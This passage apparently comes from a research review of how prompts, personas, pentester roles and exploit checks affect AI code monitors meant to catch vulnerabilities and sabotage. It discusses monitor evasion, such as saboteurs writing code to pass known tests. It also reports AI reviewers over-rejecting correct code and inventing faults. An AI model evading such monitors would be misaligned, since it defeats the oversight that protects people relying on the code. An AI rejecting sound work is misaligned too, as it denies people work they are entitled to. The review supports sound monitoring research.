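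Wording mattered most for the less obvious flaws. Some flaws, such as freeing the same memory twice, have a recognisable pattern, while others, such as a possible division by zero, can only be found by following the program's state. Asking models to identify violations raised the hit rate by 11.2 points on flaws that need reasoning and by 4.2 on flaws with a pattern. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, because models given the neutral prompt already caught about 91% of the pattern flaws and 79% of the others. Hit rates also don't account for false alarms, so these results don't show that suspicion helps models recognise subtle flaws. They do suggest that a monitor's verdicts on subtle sabotage would be unusually sensitive to the prompt, because those cases would probably be close to its threshold.

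### Discrimination and threshold in GPT 5.2

With the neutral prompt, GPT 5.2 flagged 90.09% of the vulnerable functions and 85.98% of the harmless ones. (The appendix also prints a neutral hit rate of 93.79%, but only 90.09% fits the precision and other scores beside it.) Since z(0.9009) is 1.287 and z(0.8598) is 1.079, d′ is 1.287 − 1.079, or 0.21, and c is −1.18. The same calculation for the other prompts gives:

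| Prompt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90.1% | 86.0% | 0.21 | −1.18 |
| Consequences, reassuring | 69.0% | 67.0% | 0.06 | −0.47 |
| Consequences, alarming | 90.5% | 88.7% | 0.10 | −1.26 |
| Task, reassuring | 82.7% | 79.5% | 0.12 | −0.88 |
| Task, alarming | 94.2% | 93.3% | 0.07 | −1.54 |
| Earlier verdict "safe" | 90.3% | 88.5% | 0.10 | −1.25 |
| Earlier verdict "vulnerable" | 81.1% | 77.7% | 0.12 | −0.82 |

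The threshold moves by more than one unit between the most reassuring and the most alarming prompt, while d′ stays between 0.06 and 0.21. With 435 functions of each kind, each d′ has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2, so the neutral prompt's slightly higher value could easily be due to chance.

Shahriar and colleagues measure the usefulness of a prompt differently, with a utility index. If H₀ and F₀ are the neutral hit and false-alarm rates, the index is

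UI = (H − H₀) − (F − F₀)

They compute the index only for versions that raise the hit rate, and use the higher value if both versions raise it. For GPT 5.2 and the breach warning, the index is 0.44 − 2.76, or −2.32. Only 14 of the 48 combinations had a positive index. The largest was 3.56, and none of the 14 came from the three commercial models (GPT, Claude and Gemini).

These results fit the view that suspicion doesn't help, but the index is a poor measure of discrimination. It equals twice the change in balanced accuracy, so it can rise or fall when only the threshold changes. In the earlier worked example, the role that only lowered the threshold would score +10.5. Conversely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores −4.13 when told that an analysis had marked the code as vulnerable. Its d′ hardly changes (0.27 to 0.26), but its c falls from −0.48 to −1.11.

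The index can also miss an improvement. The breach warning cut Mistral's false alarms from 83.1% to 69.9% and lowered hits by only one point, which raised d′ from −0.06 to 0.34. The index is undefined here because hits didn't rise. The warning's alarming tone probably didn't cause the gain, since the reassuring version also raised Mistral's d′, to 0.21. The same warning lowered Claude's d′ from 0.27 to about zero. With 96 comparisons against the neutral prompt in the experiment, a few changes of this size could be due to chance.

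### Flagging code without finding the flaw

In this experiment, a model scores a hit by answering "yes" for a vulnerable function, even if it misunderstands the code. Shahriar and colleagues examined nine vulnerable functions that GPT 5.2 had passed under the neutral prompt but flagged when the prompt named a principal security engineer as the author. This attribution was meant to be reassuring, but it made GPT more likely to flag code. GPT identified the real flaw in two cases, was partly right in two, and was clearly wrong in five.

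In one function, duplicate names in a file could crash the program. GPT first judged the code safe. When told to expect faults, it flagged the code, but for a dangling pointer (a reference to memory that is no longer valid) that did not exist. This counted as a correct detection, but an engineer who followed up the explanation would have found nothing wrong and might well have approved the code.

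Nine cases from one model are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show one way suspicion can inflate the hit rate. They are also evidence against the idea that alarming context only makes models read more carefully, because closer reading should uncover real flaws without producing more accusations against harmless code.

### How far near-chance detectors can settle the question

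All eight models were bad at telling the vulnerable functions from the repaired ones. When d′ is close to zero, the ROC curve lies near the diagonal, so changing the threshold moves the hit rate and false-alarm rate by about the same amount. The slope of 0.994 therefore partly reflects how hard the task was. A monitor with a d′ of 1.90 that raised its hit rate from 60% to 80% would raise its false-alarm rate by only 9.5 percentage points. In this experiment, suspicion did not give the models an ability they lacked, but the results can't show how it would affect a capable monitor.

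The answer format may have made the models look worse than they are. Shahriar and colleagues limited explanations to ten words and told the models to write nothing before the answer. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) allowed up to 32,768 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, though their prompt also asked for the verdict first. They tested 200 of the PrimeVul pairs and counted a pair as correct only if the model flagged the vulnerable function and cleared the repaired one. GPT 5.2 got 8% of pairs right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 9%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each function, but they don't show that the models were worse than chance. GPT 5.2 flags nearly everything, so it rarely clears the repaired version.

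On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, GPT 5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of cases. Its hit rate was 93% and its false alarm rate was 84%, which gives a d′ of about 0.49. That is better than the 0.21 measured on different functions but still weak, so the ten-word cap can't be the whole explanation. Longer answers can also shift the threshold. When Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked GPT-4o to explain its verdicts on one set of programs, the number of faulty programs it accepted fell from 19 to 0, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

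Some PrimeVul pairs may be impossible to judge because the danger depends on other code that calls the function. However, Cichoń and Dmitruk found signs that the models have information their verdicts don't reflect. They trained a simple classifier on the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads. Given two versions of nearly equal length, the classifier picked out the vulnerable one 78% of the time in the median model, while the written verdicts of six models they compared did so 50–57% of the time. A better prompt might get the models to use some of this information. But the classifier did little better than chance on repairs that removed code, so it may mostly have learned to notice an added safety check.

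Every condition in the main experiment, including the neutral one, had a system instruction that made the model a security reviewer. The results therefore show how added suspicion affects a monitor that is already looking for flaws. Suspicion might help more if the monitor would otherwise be reading for style or correctness, just as a warning helps people most when they haven't thought of deception.

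### Verifiers that perform well above chance

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested three models on a task they could do, which was checking worked solutions to maths problems. Of these solutions, 929 were correct and 929 contained an error. The models caught 90–97% of the faulty solutions, with d′ values between about 1.4 and 2.2.

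The experimenters kept the current question identical and changed what came before it. In one condition the model had just checked and repaired a different solution, and in another it had completed an unrelated exchange of similar length. They tested five wordings of the instruction on each of three models, and the earlier repair lowered false alarms in all 15 combinations, by 2.8 to 11.5 points. Compared with no earlier exchange, c moved towards leniency in all 15, reliably in 13, while d′ did not change reliably in any. This is the best evidence that context can shift the threshold of a capable checker without much effect on its discrimination. But d′ may have changed too, since the test was half as sensitive to changes in d′ as to changes in c, and 13 of the 15 estimates pointed to a small improvement.

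The result also held when the models could reason at length. Reasoning cut false alarms from 18.5% to 6.3% in one Qwen model and from 23.2% to 5.9% in another. The earlier repair still moved c in both models but barely changed d′.

Having repaired an error earlier is different from being told to expect faults, and it can have the opposite effect of what a theory of expectation would predict. Finding a real error in an earlier exchange made Ministral, the model that gave the clearest test, more lenient than checking a correct solution did.

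When choosing their models, Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested explicit instructions to be strict or lenient. A strongly worded instruction to be strict raised one Qwen model's false alarms by 12.3 points, but simply restating the task raised them by 6.8. A strongly worded instruction to be lenient lowered Ministral's false alarms by 13.9 points. Two Gemma models did not respond clearly to any of these wordings. The paper reports only false alarms for this comparison, so it is unclear whether the strict wording helped the models find more errors.

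Some prompts changed discrimination by telling the model about a later repair, for instance that it would have to fix the solution itself. In the two Qwen models, 13 of these comparisons showed a reliable change in d′, and all 13 were declines. Ministral had one reliable gain. An instruction that seems to concern only responsibility can thus make a checker worse at telling correct solutions from faulty ones, so designers should also measure how adversarial roles affect discrimination.

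### Accusations that a model can check

A model can check a specific claim, such as "this function never checks the length of its input", against particular lines of code, but "this code is vulnerable" is too general to verify that way. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) attached specific claims to PrimeVul functions as notes that appeared to come from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. In some notes, they falsely told the model that a missing check was present, and in others that a repaired function still lacked its check. They also showed the model true notes about the same operations for comparison.

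False assurances lowered the hit rate by 11 points in DeepSeek's chat model and by 13 to 19 points in four of seven other models. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. They often raised it, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. In a replication on seven new models, false assurances moved verdicts towards their claim by 16 points more than false alarms did (95% interval: 10 to 24).

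Liu and Gao argue that if only the models' willingness to flag had changed, verdicts would have moved by similar amounts in both directions, so something else must be happening. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a model that already flags nearly everything can't be pushed much further towards flagging. Liu and Gao acknowledge that the size of the asymmetry depends on how much room a model has to move in each direction. However, the models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances in their written answers, which supports Liu and Gao's interpretation.

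This resembles the pattern in people, who gain most from suspicion when they have something to check. A specific accusation can give a model something to search for, and the search can clear honest code as well as expose a flaw. But true notes raised accuracy by only about two points, so a model pointed to the right lines may still misjudge them.

### Whether an expert persona changes accuracy

Adversarial prompts often give the monitor an identity, such as pentester, as well as telling it to be suspicious. In human lie detection, a professional identity seemed to make people more confident and more biased towards guilt without improving their judgement. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 lie-detection studies on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older, small model. The studies varied the model's persona along with the type of statement,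 the share of lies and other conditions. The model's highest accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about feelings towards friends.

In one of these studies, the model recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, according to Michigan State University's news site (MSUToday, 2025). Those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.21 and a bias (c) of about −0.97, compared with about 0.20 and 0.18 for the human averages from the earlier meta-analysis. The model was about as bad as people at separating lies from truths, but it presumed that statements were lies, whereas people tend to presume they are true. It was more likely to judge statements true when they didn't come from an interrogation, but Markowitz concluded that this sensitivity to context "didn't make it better at spotting lies".

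Research on other tasks gives little reason to expect that an expert title alone will help a monitor much. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found that expert personas usually improved performance or made no significant difference. Irrelevant details in the persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts on 1,140 open-ended questions with 38 expert roles, and found that the answers differed little in overall quality but substantially in style. A change in style could easily mislead anyone who judges a monitor by how professional its reports sound.

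*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports less favorable results on tests of knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. A shift in the threshold for flagging can't explain this loss, because answering multiple-choice questions doesn't involve flagging anything. However, models trained on long chains of reasoning did better overall with a persona. An expert persona helped them no more than a random one, which suggests that the extra text mattered more than the expertise.

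One of their personas, a "Safety Monitor", is close to the role of an AI monitor. It raised the share of attacks the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, a set of requests designed to get past a model's safety training. But this is again a hit rate without a false-alarm rate, so the persona may only have made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

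## Asking the monitor to build an attack or explain a fault

Telling a monitor to expect faults mostly moves its threshold for reporting them, and giving it an expert title does little for its accuracy. An adversarial role can also add a step before the verdict, such as writing an attack on the code or explaining what is wrong with it. This extra work might turn up evidence that an ordinary review would miss, or it might just produce more complaints.

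### The pentester prompt

The most promising result comes from MOSAIC-Bench. Steinberg and Gal assembled 199 changes to web applications that each open a security hole. They confirmed each hole by installing the changed application and running a script that attacked it. A change counted as vulnerable only if the attack had a visible effect, such as reading a restricted file. They also rechecked 100 successful attacks by hand, and all were real.

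Five language models reviewed these changes under the neutral prompt and the pentester prompt described earlier. The pentester first lists what the change modifies, then writes the most promising attack, and finally classifies the flaw and gives its verdict. It may decline the change only if it has a working exploit, but it never runs the exploit, so "working" means only that it predicts the exploit would work.

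The table gives the share of the 199 vulnerable changes that each reviewer approved. It includes a third condition, in which the reviewer kept the neutral prompt but could search the whole codebase.

| Reviewer | Neutral, diff only | Neutral, whole codebase | Pentester, diff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.6% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.1% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT 5.3 | 24.6% | 13.1% | 5.5% |
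| GPT 5.4 | 27.6% | 13.1% | 17.6% |
| Gemma-4 | 59.8% | 70.9% | 11.6% |

All five reviewers missed fewer holes when prompted to act as pentesters. Gemma-4, a small open model that costs about a tenth of a cent per review, improved the most. It caught 40% of the holes with the neutral prompt and 88% with the pentester prompt. Semgrep, a conventional code scanner, caught 44%.

GPT 5.4 gained much less, and did better with the neutral prompt and the whole codebase than when prompted as a pentester with only the diff. Gemma-4 did worse with the whole codebase, perhaps because the extra text distracted it. So the best way to help a reviewer find more evidence seems to depend on the model.

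These are all miss rates, so they can't show whether the reviewers discriminated better. Under the equal-variance model, a lower threshold alone could have raised Sonnet's hit rate from 78.4% to 97.0% if its false-alarm rate had also risen from, say, 2% to 17%. Steinberg and Gal didn't measure Sonnet's false alarms under either prompt.

### Whether Gemma-4 became a better detector

They did measure false alarms for Gemma-4 as a pentester. It reviewed 608 changes that eight popular open-source projects had accepted during 2025, and declined 28, or 4.6%. There is no matching figure for the neutral prompt, but we can work out what it would have to be if the role had only moved the threshold.

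With the pentester prompt, z(0.884) is 1.195 and z(0.046) is −1.685, so d′ is about 2.88. The neutral hit rate was 40.2%, and z(0.402) is −0.248. If the role left d′ unchanged, the neutral false-alarm rate F must satisfy

−0.248 − z(F) = 2.88

which gives z(F) = −3.13 and F of about 0.09%. In other words, the neutral Gemma-4 would have declined only about one harmless change in 1,100. If it declined more than that, the pentester prompt improved its discrimination. Sampling error in the 4.6% moves this bound only to between 0.05% and 0.16%. Unequal variances would probably make it stricter, because if the evidence varies more across harmful changes than harmless ones, the neutral rate has to be even lower.

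A false-alarm rate below 0.1% seems implausible for a small model that can reject a change for any quality or correctness problem. If the hits and false alarms came from comparable code, the result would be good evidence of an improvement.

Unfortunately, the harmless changes came from very different code than the vulnerable ones. The vulnerable changes all affect the security of a handful of web applications, while a random sample of accepted changes to Django or Node.js probably includes many edits to documentation, tests and other things that nobody could attack. Gemma-4's false-alarm rate ranged from zero in two projects to 12% in gorilla/mux. Steinberg and Gal report that the 28 declined changes resembled the flaws in the benchmark, which suggests that false alarms would be more common on harmless changes of the same kind as the vulnerable ones.

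The bound is very sensitive to this:

| Pentester false alarms on comparable harmless changes | Neutral false alarms that would make the gain a pure threshold shift |
|---|---|
| 4.6% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 2.5% |

A neutral reviewer could plausibly decline 1% of harmless changes, and a pentester could plausibly decline 20%. The calculation therefore makes a pure threshold shift unlikely only if the 4.6% roughly holds for comparable code. Running the neutral prompt on the same 608 changes would help and cost about 60 cents, but safe versions of the 199 vulnerable changes would provide a much better comparison.

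The choice of test items may also have favoured the pentester prompt. Steinberg and Gal say that they curated the changes against reviewers with the neutral prompt, although they write in an appendix that reviewers' results did not feed back into the curation. If changes were more likely to stay in the benchmark when neutral reviewers approved them, the neutral miss rates are too high. Any new prompt would then look better, just as students picked for one bad exam result tend to improve on the next. Steinberg and Gal also point out that the benchmark doesn't test the pentester prompt against an attacker who knows about it and designs changes to get past it.

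Finally, the experiment didn't test the reviewer's pentester persona separately from the three steps, so it can't show which caused the effect. The steps are the more likely cause, because other studies found little benefit from expert titles.

### Asking for explanations and fixes

Giving a reviewer more work doesn't always help. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen used more than 700 small Python tasks, each with one correct and one faulty program. The models read the task and one program, without running anything, and judged whether the program met the requirement. They had to give only a yes or no under one prompt, add an explanation under a second, and add both an explanation and a fix under a third.

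On MBPP, the largest set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 74.1% when it also had to explain, and 87.9% when it had to explain and propose a fix. Asking for more than a verdict could catch few additional faulty programs, because GPT-4o had accepted only 3.7% of them when it gave a verdict alone.

GPT-4o was the most extreme case. The table compares the verdict-only and full prompts for all five models on MBPP. The d′ values come from applying the standard formula to the published rates, counting each rejection as a flag.

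| Model | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% → 87.9% | 3.7% → about 0% | 2.15 → unclear |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% → 39.6% | 10.3% → 7.7% | 1.66 → 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% → 62.3% | 6.6% → 5.4% | 1.29 → 1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% → 88.2% | 3.6% → 1.9% | 1.14 → 0.89 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% → 74.3% | 5.3% → 4.3% | 1.34 → 1.06 |

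Gemini and Claude became slightly stricter, but their ability to tell correct programs from faulty ones barely changed. Llama and Mistral became much stricter and, if anything, a little worse at telling the two apart. GPT-4o's d′ can't be computed reliably when it accepts almost no faulty programs, but its results also look like a threshold shift. If its d′ had stayed at 2.15 when it started explaining its verdicts, it would be expected to accept about one of the 513 faulty programs, and it accepted none.

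Asking only for an explanation made Llama reject even more correct programs (91.9%), but it lowered the share Mistral rejected from 60.9% to 47.8%.

The order of the steps may explain why the extra work didn't help. In the full prompt, the model answers yes or no first, and has to explain and fix the program only if the answer was no. Its verdict can't use an explanation it hasn't written yet. The instructions for the later steps can still affect the verdict, because they suggest that there is something to fix, and only a "no" lets the model complete them. The pentester prompt puts the verdict last, so the attempted attack can inform it.

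### The faults that models invent

Across all the models and sets of tasks, Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations in which a model gave nonexistent faults as its reason for rejecting a correct program.

| Invented fault | Share |
|---|---|
| Logic error: the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 48.2% |
| Added requirement: the program breaks a rule that the task never set | 14.1% |
| Boundary error: the program is off by one or mishandles a limit | 13.2% |
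| Misread specification: the task asks for something other than what it says | 11.7% |
| All others, including style, speed and rounding | 12.8% |

Most of these complaints are about what the program does, so a reader can't dismiss them as fussiness about style. A good reviewer would make the same kind of complaint about a program that really was broken. Claims of logic errors often didn't include an input on which the program would fail, so the reader has to work out whether they are true.

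Explanations were unreliable even when the verdict was right. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty program under the full prompt, it identified the right type of bug in its explanation in only 58–71% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. It also contradicted itself 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected a program that it had described as fine in its explanation.

In an earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) tried a prompt that doesn't presuppose a fault. The model summarises what the task requires, separately describes what the code does, and then compares the two. GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of the correct programs in one set with this prompt, compared with 52.4% when it gave only a verdict and 11.0% when it also had to give an explanation and a fix. This looks like a better procedure,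 but the experiment included no faulty programs, so the prompt may also make the model accept more of those.

### Running the proposed fix

A proposed fix has one advantage over an explanation, which is that a computer can run it. Jin and Chen used this to build a filter for rejections. Whenever a model rejects a program and offers a fix, the filter runs both versions on the tests that come with the task and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. What happens next depends on the results:

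- If both versions pass and behave the same way, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter accepts the program.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the model has broken a working program, and the filter accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the fault was real, and the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter goes back to the task's own tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

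Unlike the prompt changes, the filter clearly improved discrimination. On MBPP, it cut GPT-4o's rejections of correct programs from 88.7% to 40.0% and raised its acceptances of faulty ones from zero to only 0.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrong rejections fell from 61.2% to 27.2% and wrong acceptances rose from 5.3% to 5.6%, which raises d′ from about 1.3 to 2.2.

Part of this success comes from the tests, which are the ones the benchmark supplies to check whether programs are correct. Someone with tests this good could check programs by running them, without using a language model. On QuixBugs, where the tests are less thorough, four of the five models accepted faulty programs slightly more often after filtering.

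The filter would also be risky against sabotage because it clears any program that passes the tests. A saboteur who can see or guess the tests will write code that passes them, and the filter could then overturn a monitor's correct flag. Using a successful run to confirm a flag is safer than using passed tests to cancel one.

### Why a working attack is better evidence than a complaint

The likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule shows how much a rejection is worth as evidence. When GPT-4o gave only a verdict on MBPP, it rejected 96.3% of faulty programs and 35.9% of correct ones, so a rejection multiplied the odds of a fault by about 2.7. With the full prompt, it rejected nearly all faulty programs but also 87.9% of correct ones, and the ratio fell to about 1.1. The model wrote more about each fault, but its rejections carried almost no information. (Its approvals became very informative, but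 it rarely gave any.)

A plausible complaint is weak evidence because a model can write one about almost any program. It can write "this function mishandles empty input" just as easily when the claim is false. An attack has to work when run, so if the function handles empty input properly, the attack fails, however convincing its description. Working attacks should therefore be common for vulnerable code and very rare for sound code, which gives them a high likelihood ratio. Anyone can also rerun an attack without trusting the model that wrote it.

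Models often find it much easier to reject a program than to show what is wrong with it. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,046 faulty programs from programming contests. All had passed the standard tests before somebody found an input that broke them, so their faults were fairly subtle. Without tools, the small model Qwen3.6-35B rejected 88% of the programs but supplied an input that broke the program for only 11%. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 76% and broke 67%. Since every program was faulty, the smaller model looks better if we count only rejections.

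Training can widen this gap. Deng and colleagues first rewarded Qwen only for correct verdicts, on a set in which 85% of the programs were faulty. It nearly stopped testing programs, and its accuracy on new ones stayed at 56–58%. They then gave a correct rejection 0.05 points without evidence and up to 1 point with an input that broke the program. The share of faulty programs that the model could break rose from 41% to 63%, and its accuracy on a mixed set of correct and faulty programs rose from 71% to 87%. This is good evidence that demanding proof can make a reviewer more discriminating as well as more careful, though an instruction in a prompt may not have the same effect as training.

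### Exploits that only look as if they work

An exploit that nobody runs is weak evidence of a bug. In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 96 true and 96 false bug reports about large programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. They asked the agents either to write an exploit that triggered the bug or to say that this was impossible. The agents could run code, but they submitted an exploit for nearly every report, true or false. Some of the exploits were separate programs that imitated the software without interacting with it.

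AnyPoC adds one agent that checks the facts in the bug report before any exploit is written, and another that checks the exploit afterwards. The second checker has no access to the earlier agents' reasoning. It decides what result would show that the bug is real, runs the exploit in a fresh copy of the system, and relies only on what it observes. The table counts every exploit that each system submitted, valid or not, because a user would see them all.

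| System | Exploit submitted, true reports | Exploit submitted, false reports | Likelihood ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98% | 96% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 71% | 15% | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Codex | 91% | 85% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 66% | 4% | 16 | 2.1 |

Exploits were almost worthless as evidence unless they were checked, but those that survived checking were strong evidence. The comparison somewhat favours AnyPoC, because it had already rejected half of the false reports in an earlier run. But the gain was about as large on the human-written reports that Zhao and colleagues collected separately. AnyPoC also cost about twice as much per report, but running Claude Code twice instead didn't solve the problem, since it declined to write an exploit both times for only four of the 192 reports.

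This matters for the pentester prompt, which has no checking step. Reviewers given this prompt could have written convincing attacks on harmless changes, as the coding agents did. Gemma-4's 4.6% false-alarm rate suggests that it usually didn't, at least on ordinary changes. One difference is that the coding agents were told in a report that there was a bug, whereas the pentester had to find one.

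Adding reviewers does not replace running the attack. In Agarwal (2026), *Refute-or-Promote*, all ten review agents agreed that OpenSSL had a flaw that would let an attacker decrypt messages by observing how the software responded to altered ones. Each assumed that two kinds of altered message would produce different responses. When another agent compiled OpenSSL and tested it, the responses were identical.

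Running an exploit can also mislead if the exploit's own code determines whether it succeeded. In the same project, an exploit for another library reported a leak but had detected only its own calculation. *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of mistake is common. Its system wrote exploits for 20 known flaws in Java programs. Of these exploits, 116 ran properly and reported success, but only 65 of those had reached the part of the program that contained the flaw. A monitor's exploit therefore needs a success test that the monitor didn't write, or at least one that a separate checker has examined.

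### Requiring proof before a flag

One could go further and ignore any flag that doesn't come with a working attack. Results from Deng and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the effect. On their harder contest problems, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right verdict on 82.4% of programs and broke 87.6% of the faulty ones. Two thirds of the programs were faulty, so missed faults can account for at most about 8 of the 17.6 percentage points of error. To produce the rest, the model must have rejected more than a quarter of the correct programs. None of those rejections came with an input that broke the program, so the rule would have removed them all and still caught 87.6% of the faulty programs.

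Contest problems suit this rule unusually well. Each has a precise statement and a reference solution, so a program can check whether an input is valid and whether the output is wrong. Most code that monitors review has neither, so somebody has to judge what the code was supposed to do.

The rule also treats a failed attack as if it showed that the code was safe. In AnyPoC, the checked systems submitted no exploit for about a third of the true bugs. In one of Agarwal's cases, reviewers unanimously dismissed a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because an attack seemed to need a file of at least 174 megabytes. An agent with a different task later found that a 4.8-kilobyte file was enough, and the flaw turned out to be a real vulnerability. A monitor for sabotage should probably treat a working attack as a reason to act at once, but leave its suspicion score unchanged when it can't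 find one.

Even a perfect demonstration does not show whether anyone intended the harm. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated tests that passed on the old version of a program and failed on the new one. Such a test proves that a change altered the program's behaviour, but the engineer who made it may have intended that. The researchers contacted engineers about 41 of these failures. Only 8 were real faults, 4 of which would have caused serious problems.

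The experiment also compared two ways of looking for bugs. One method treated every change as a bug and wrote tests to expose it. The other inferred what the author was trying to do, listed ways it could go wrong, and wrote tests for those risks. The first method found a failing test for 4.0% of changes, and the second found one for 7.9% with fewer tests. Most of these failures had no confirmed cause, so the comparison doesn't show which method found more real faults. Still, a specific list of risks seems to guide the search better than general suspicion does.

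Engineers at Meta could dismiss a false alarm within minutes because they knew what they had intended, but a monitor that suspects sabotage can't settle the question by asking the author.

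## Devil's advocates in human groups

The pentester prompt assigned a duty to attack the code and also gave a procedure for doing it, so its results can't isolate the effect of the duty. Researchers in psychology and management have studied the duty to oppose since the late 1960s, usually by telling one member of a group to argue against whatever the others favour.

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a short history in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In 1587 the Church began to use a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for instance by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. It abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who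 sincerely thought she was a fraud, to make the case against her. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

### Two ways to oppose a plan

Management researchers adapted the idea for companies choosing a strategy. In a typical version of devil's advocacy, part of the group writes a plan and lists the assumptions behind it. The advocate then attacks both, without having to propose an alternative. The planners revise the plan and the advocate attacks it again, until the group is willing to adopt it.

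Dialectical inquiry starts the same way, but the opponents have to produce their own plan. They suppose that the planners' main assumptions are false and work out what the company should do in that case. The two sides debate, agree on which assumptions to keep, and build a final plan on them. Richard Cosier, a management researcher, saw the requirement to propose an alternative as the fundamental difference between the techniques.

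Suppose a company wants to build a second factory because it expects demand to grow. A devil's advocate might object that the forecast relies on one good year. Under dialectical inquiry, the opponents would assume that demand stays flat and perhaps propose renting spare capacity from a competitor. Having to defend a counterproposal probably discourages careless objections, but it can also discourage valid ones, because a plan may have a serious fault even if nobody can think of a better one.

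Experiments compare these techniques with one of two ordinary procedures. In the consensus procedure, groups talk until they agree. In the expert approach, which Schwenk (1984) describes in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, decision-makers rely on analyses and proposals from specialist staff.

### What the planning experiments found

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of these techniques over fifty years. Case studies and field studies supported dialectical inquiry, while experiments favoured devil's advocacy. The field studies mostly involved working managers and the experiments mostly students, so the results could differ because of the people, the setting or the weaker controls in field research.

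Fjermestad cites one of the best-known experiments, by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), as part of the evidence that both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry can improve decisions. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989), a follow-up with middle managers, supports this. Groups using either technique made better decisions than consensus groups and reconsidered their own assumptions more, with no difference between the two techniques. Members of the consensus groups accepted their group's decision more readily, and all three kinds of group improved with practice.

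*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) suggests that structured conflict makes better use of members' individual abilities. Groups using either technique produced better recommendations and assumptions than their own members did on average. This is a fairly low standard, because a group can meet it just by adopting its best member's plan.

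Which technique works better seems to depend on the experiment. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) found that devil's advocacy led groups to consider more alternatives and choose a better recommendation than either dialectical inquiry or the expert approach. Groups that communicated by computer also considered more alternatives than groups that met in person, but needed more rounds of voting to agree. In Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, 25 groups worked on a loosely defined planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer, whereas in the 1986 experiment dialectical inquiry had produced the better assumptions. Two experiments with a business game, reported in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), also favoured dialectical inquiry for long-term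 planning.

Meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically, has not fully settled the disagreement. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, applied it to a disputed set of strategy studies and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of them. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite Schwenk's second meta-analysis (1990) as evidence that assigned opposition improves group decisions, but warn that the improvement might come from the structure these techniques give a discussion rather than from the dissent.

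It is also unclear why the groups improved. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, point out that the experiments usually gave every member the same information. Hearing an objection may therefore have helped each person make better use of facts they already had. Earlier studies found the same benefit when individuals read a written critique on their own. This is somewhat encouraging for AI monitors, which often work alone. But someone else wrote the critiques in those studies, while a monitor with an adversarial role has to write its own.

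### When each member holds part of the evidence

Groups can also fail because nobody mentions a crucial fact. Psychologists study this with tasks called hidden profiles, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong answer and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts each member holds alone. In the first such experiment, by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the information was divided among them.

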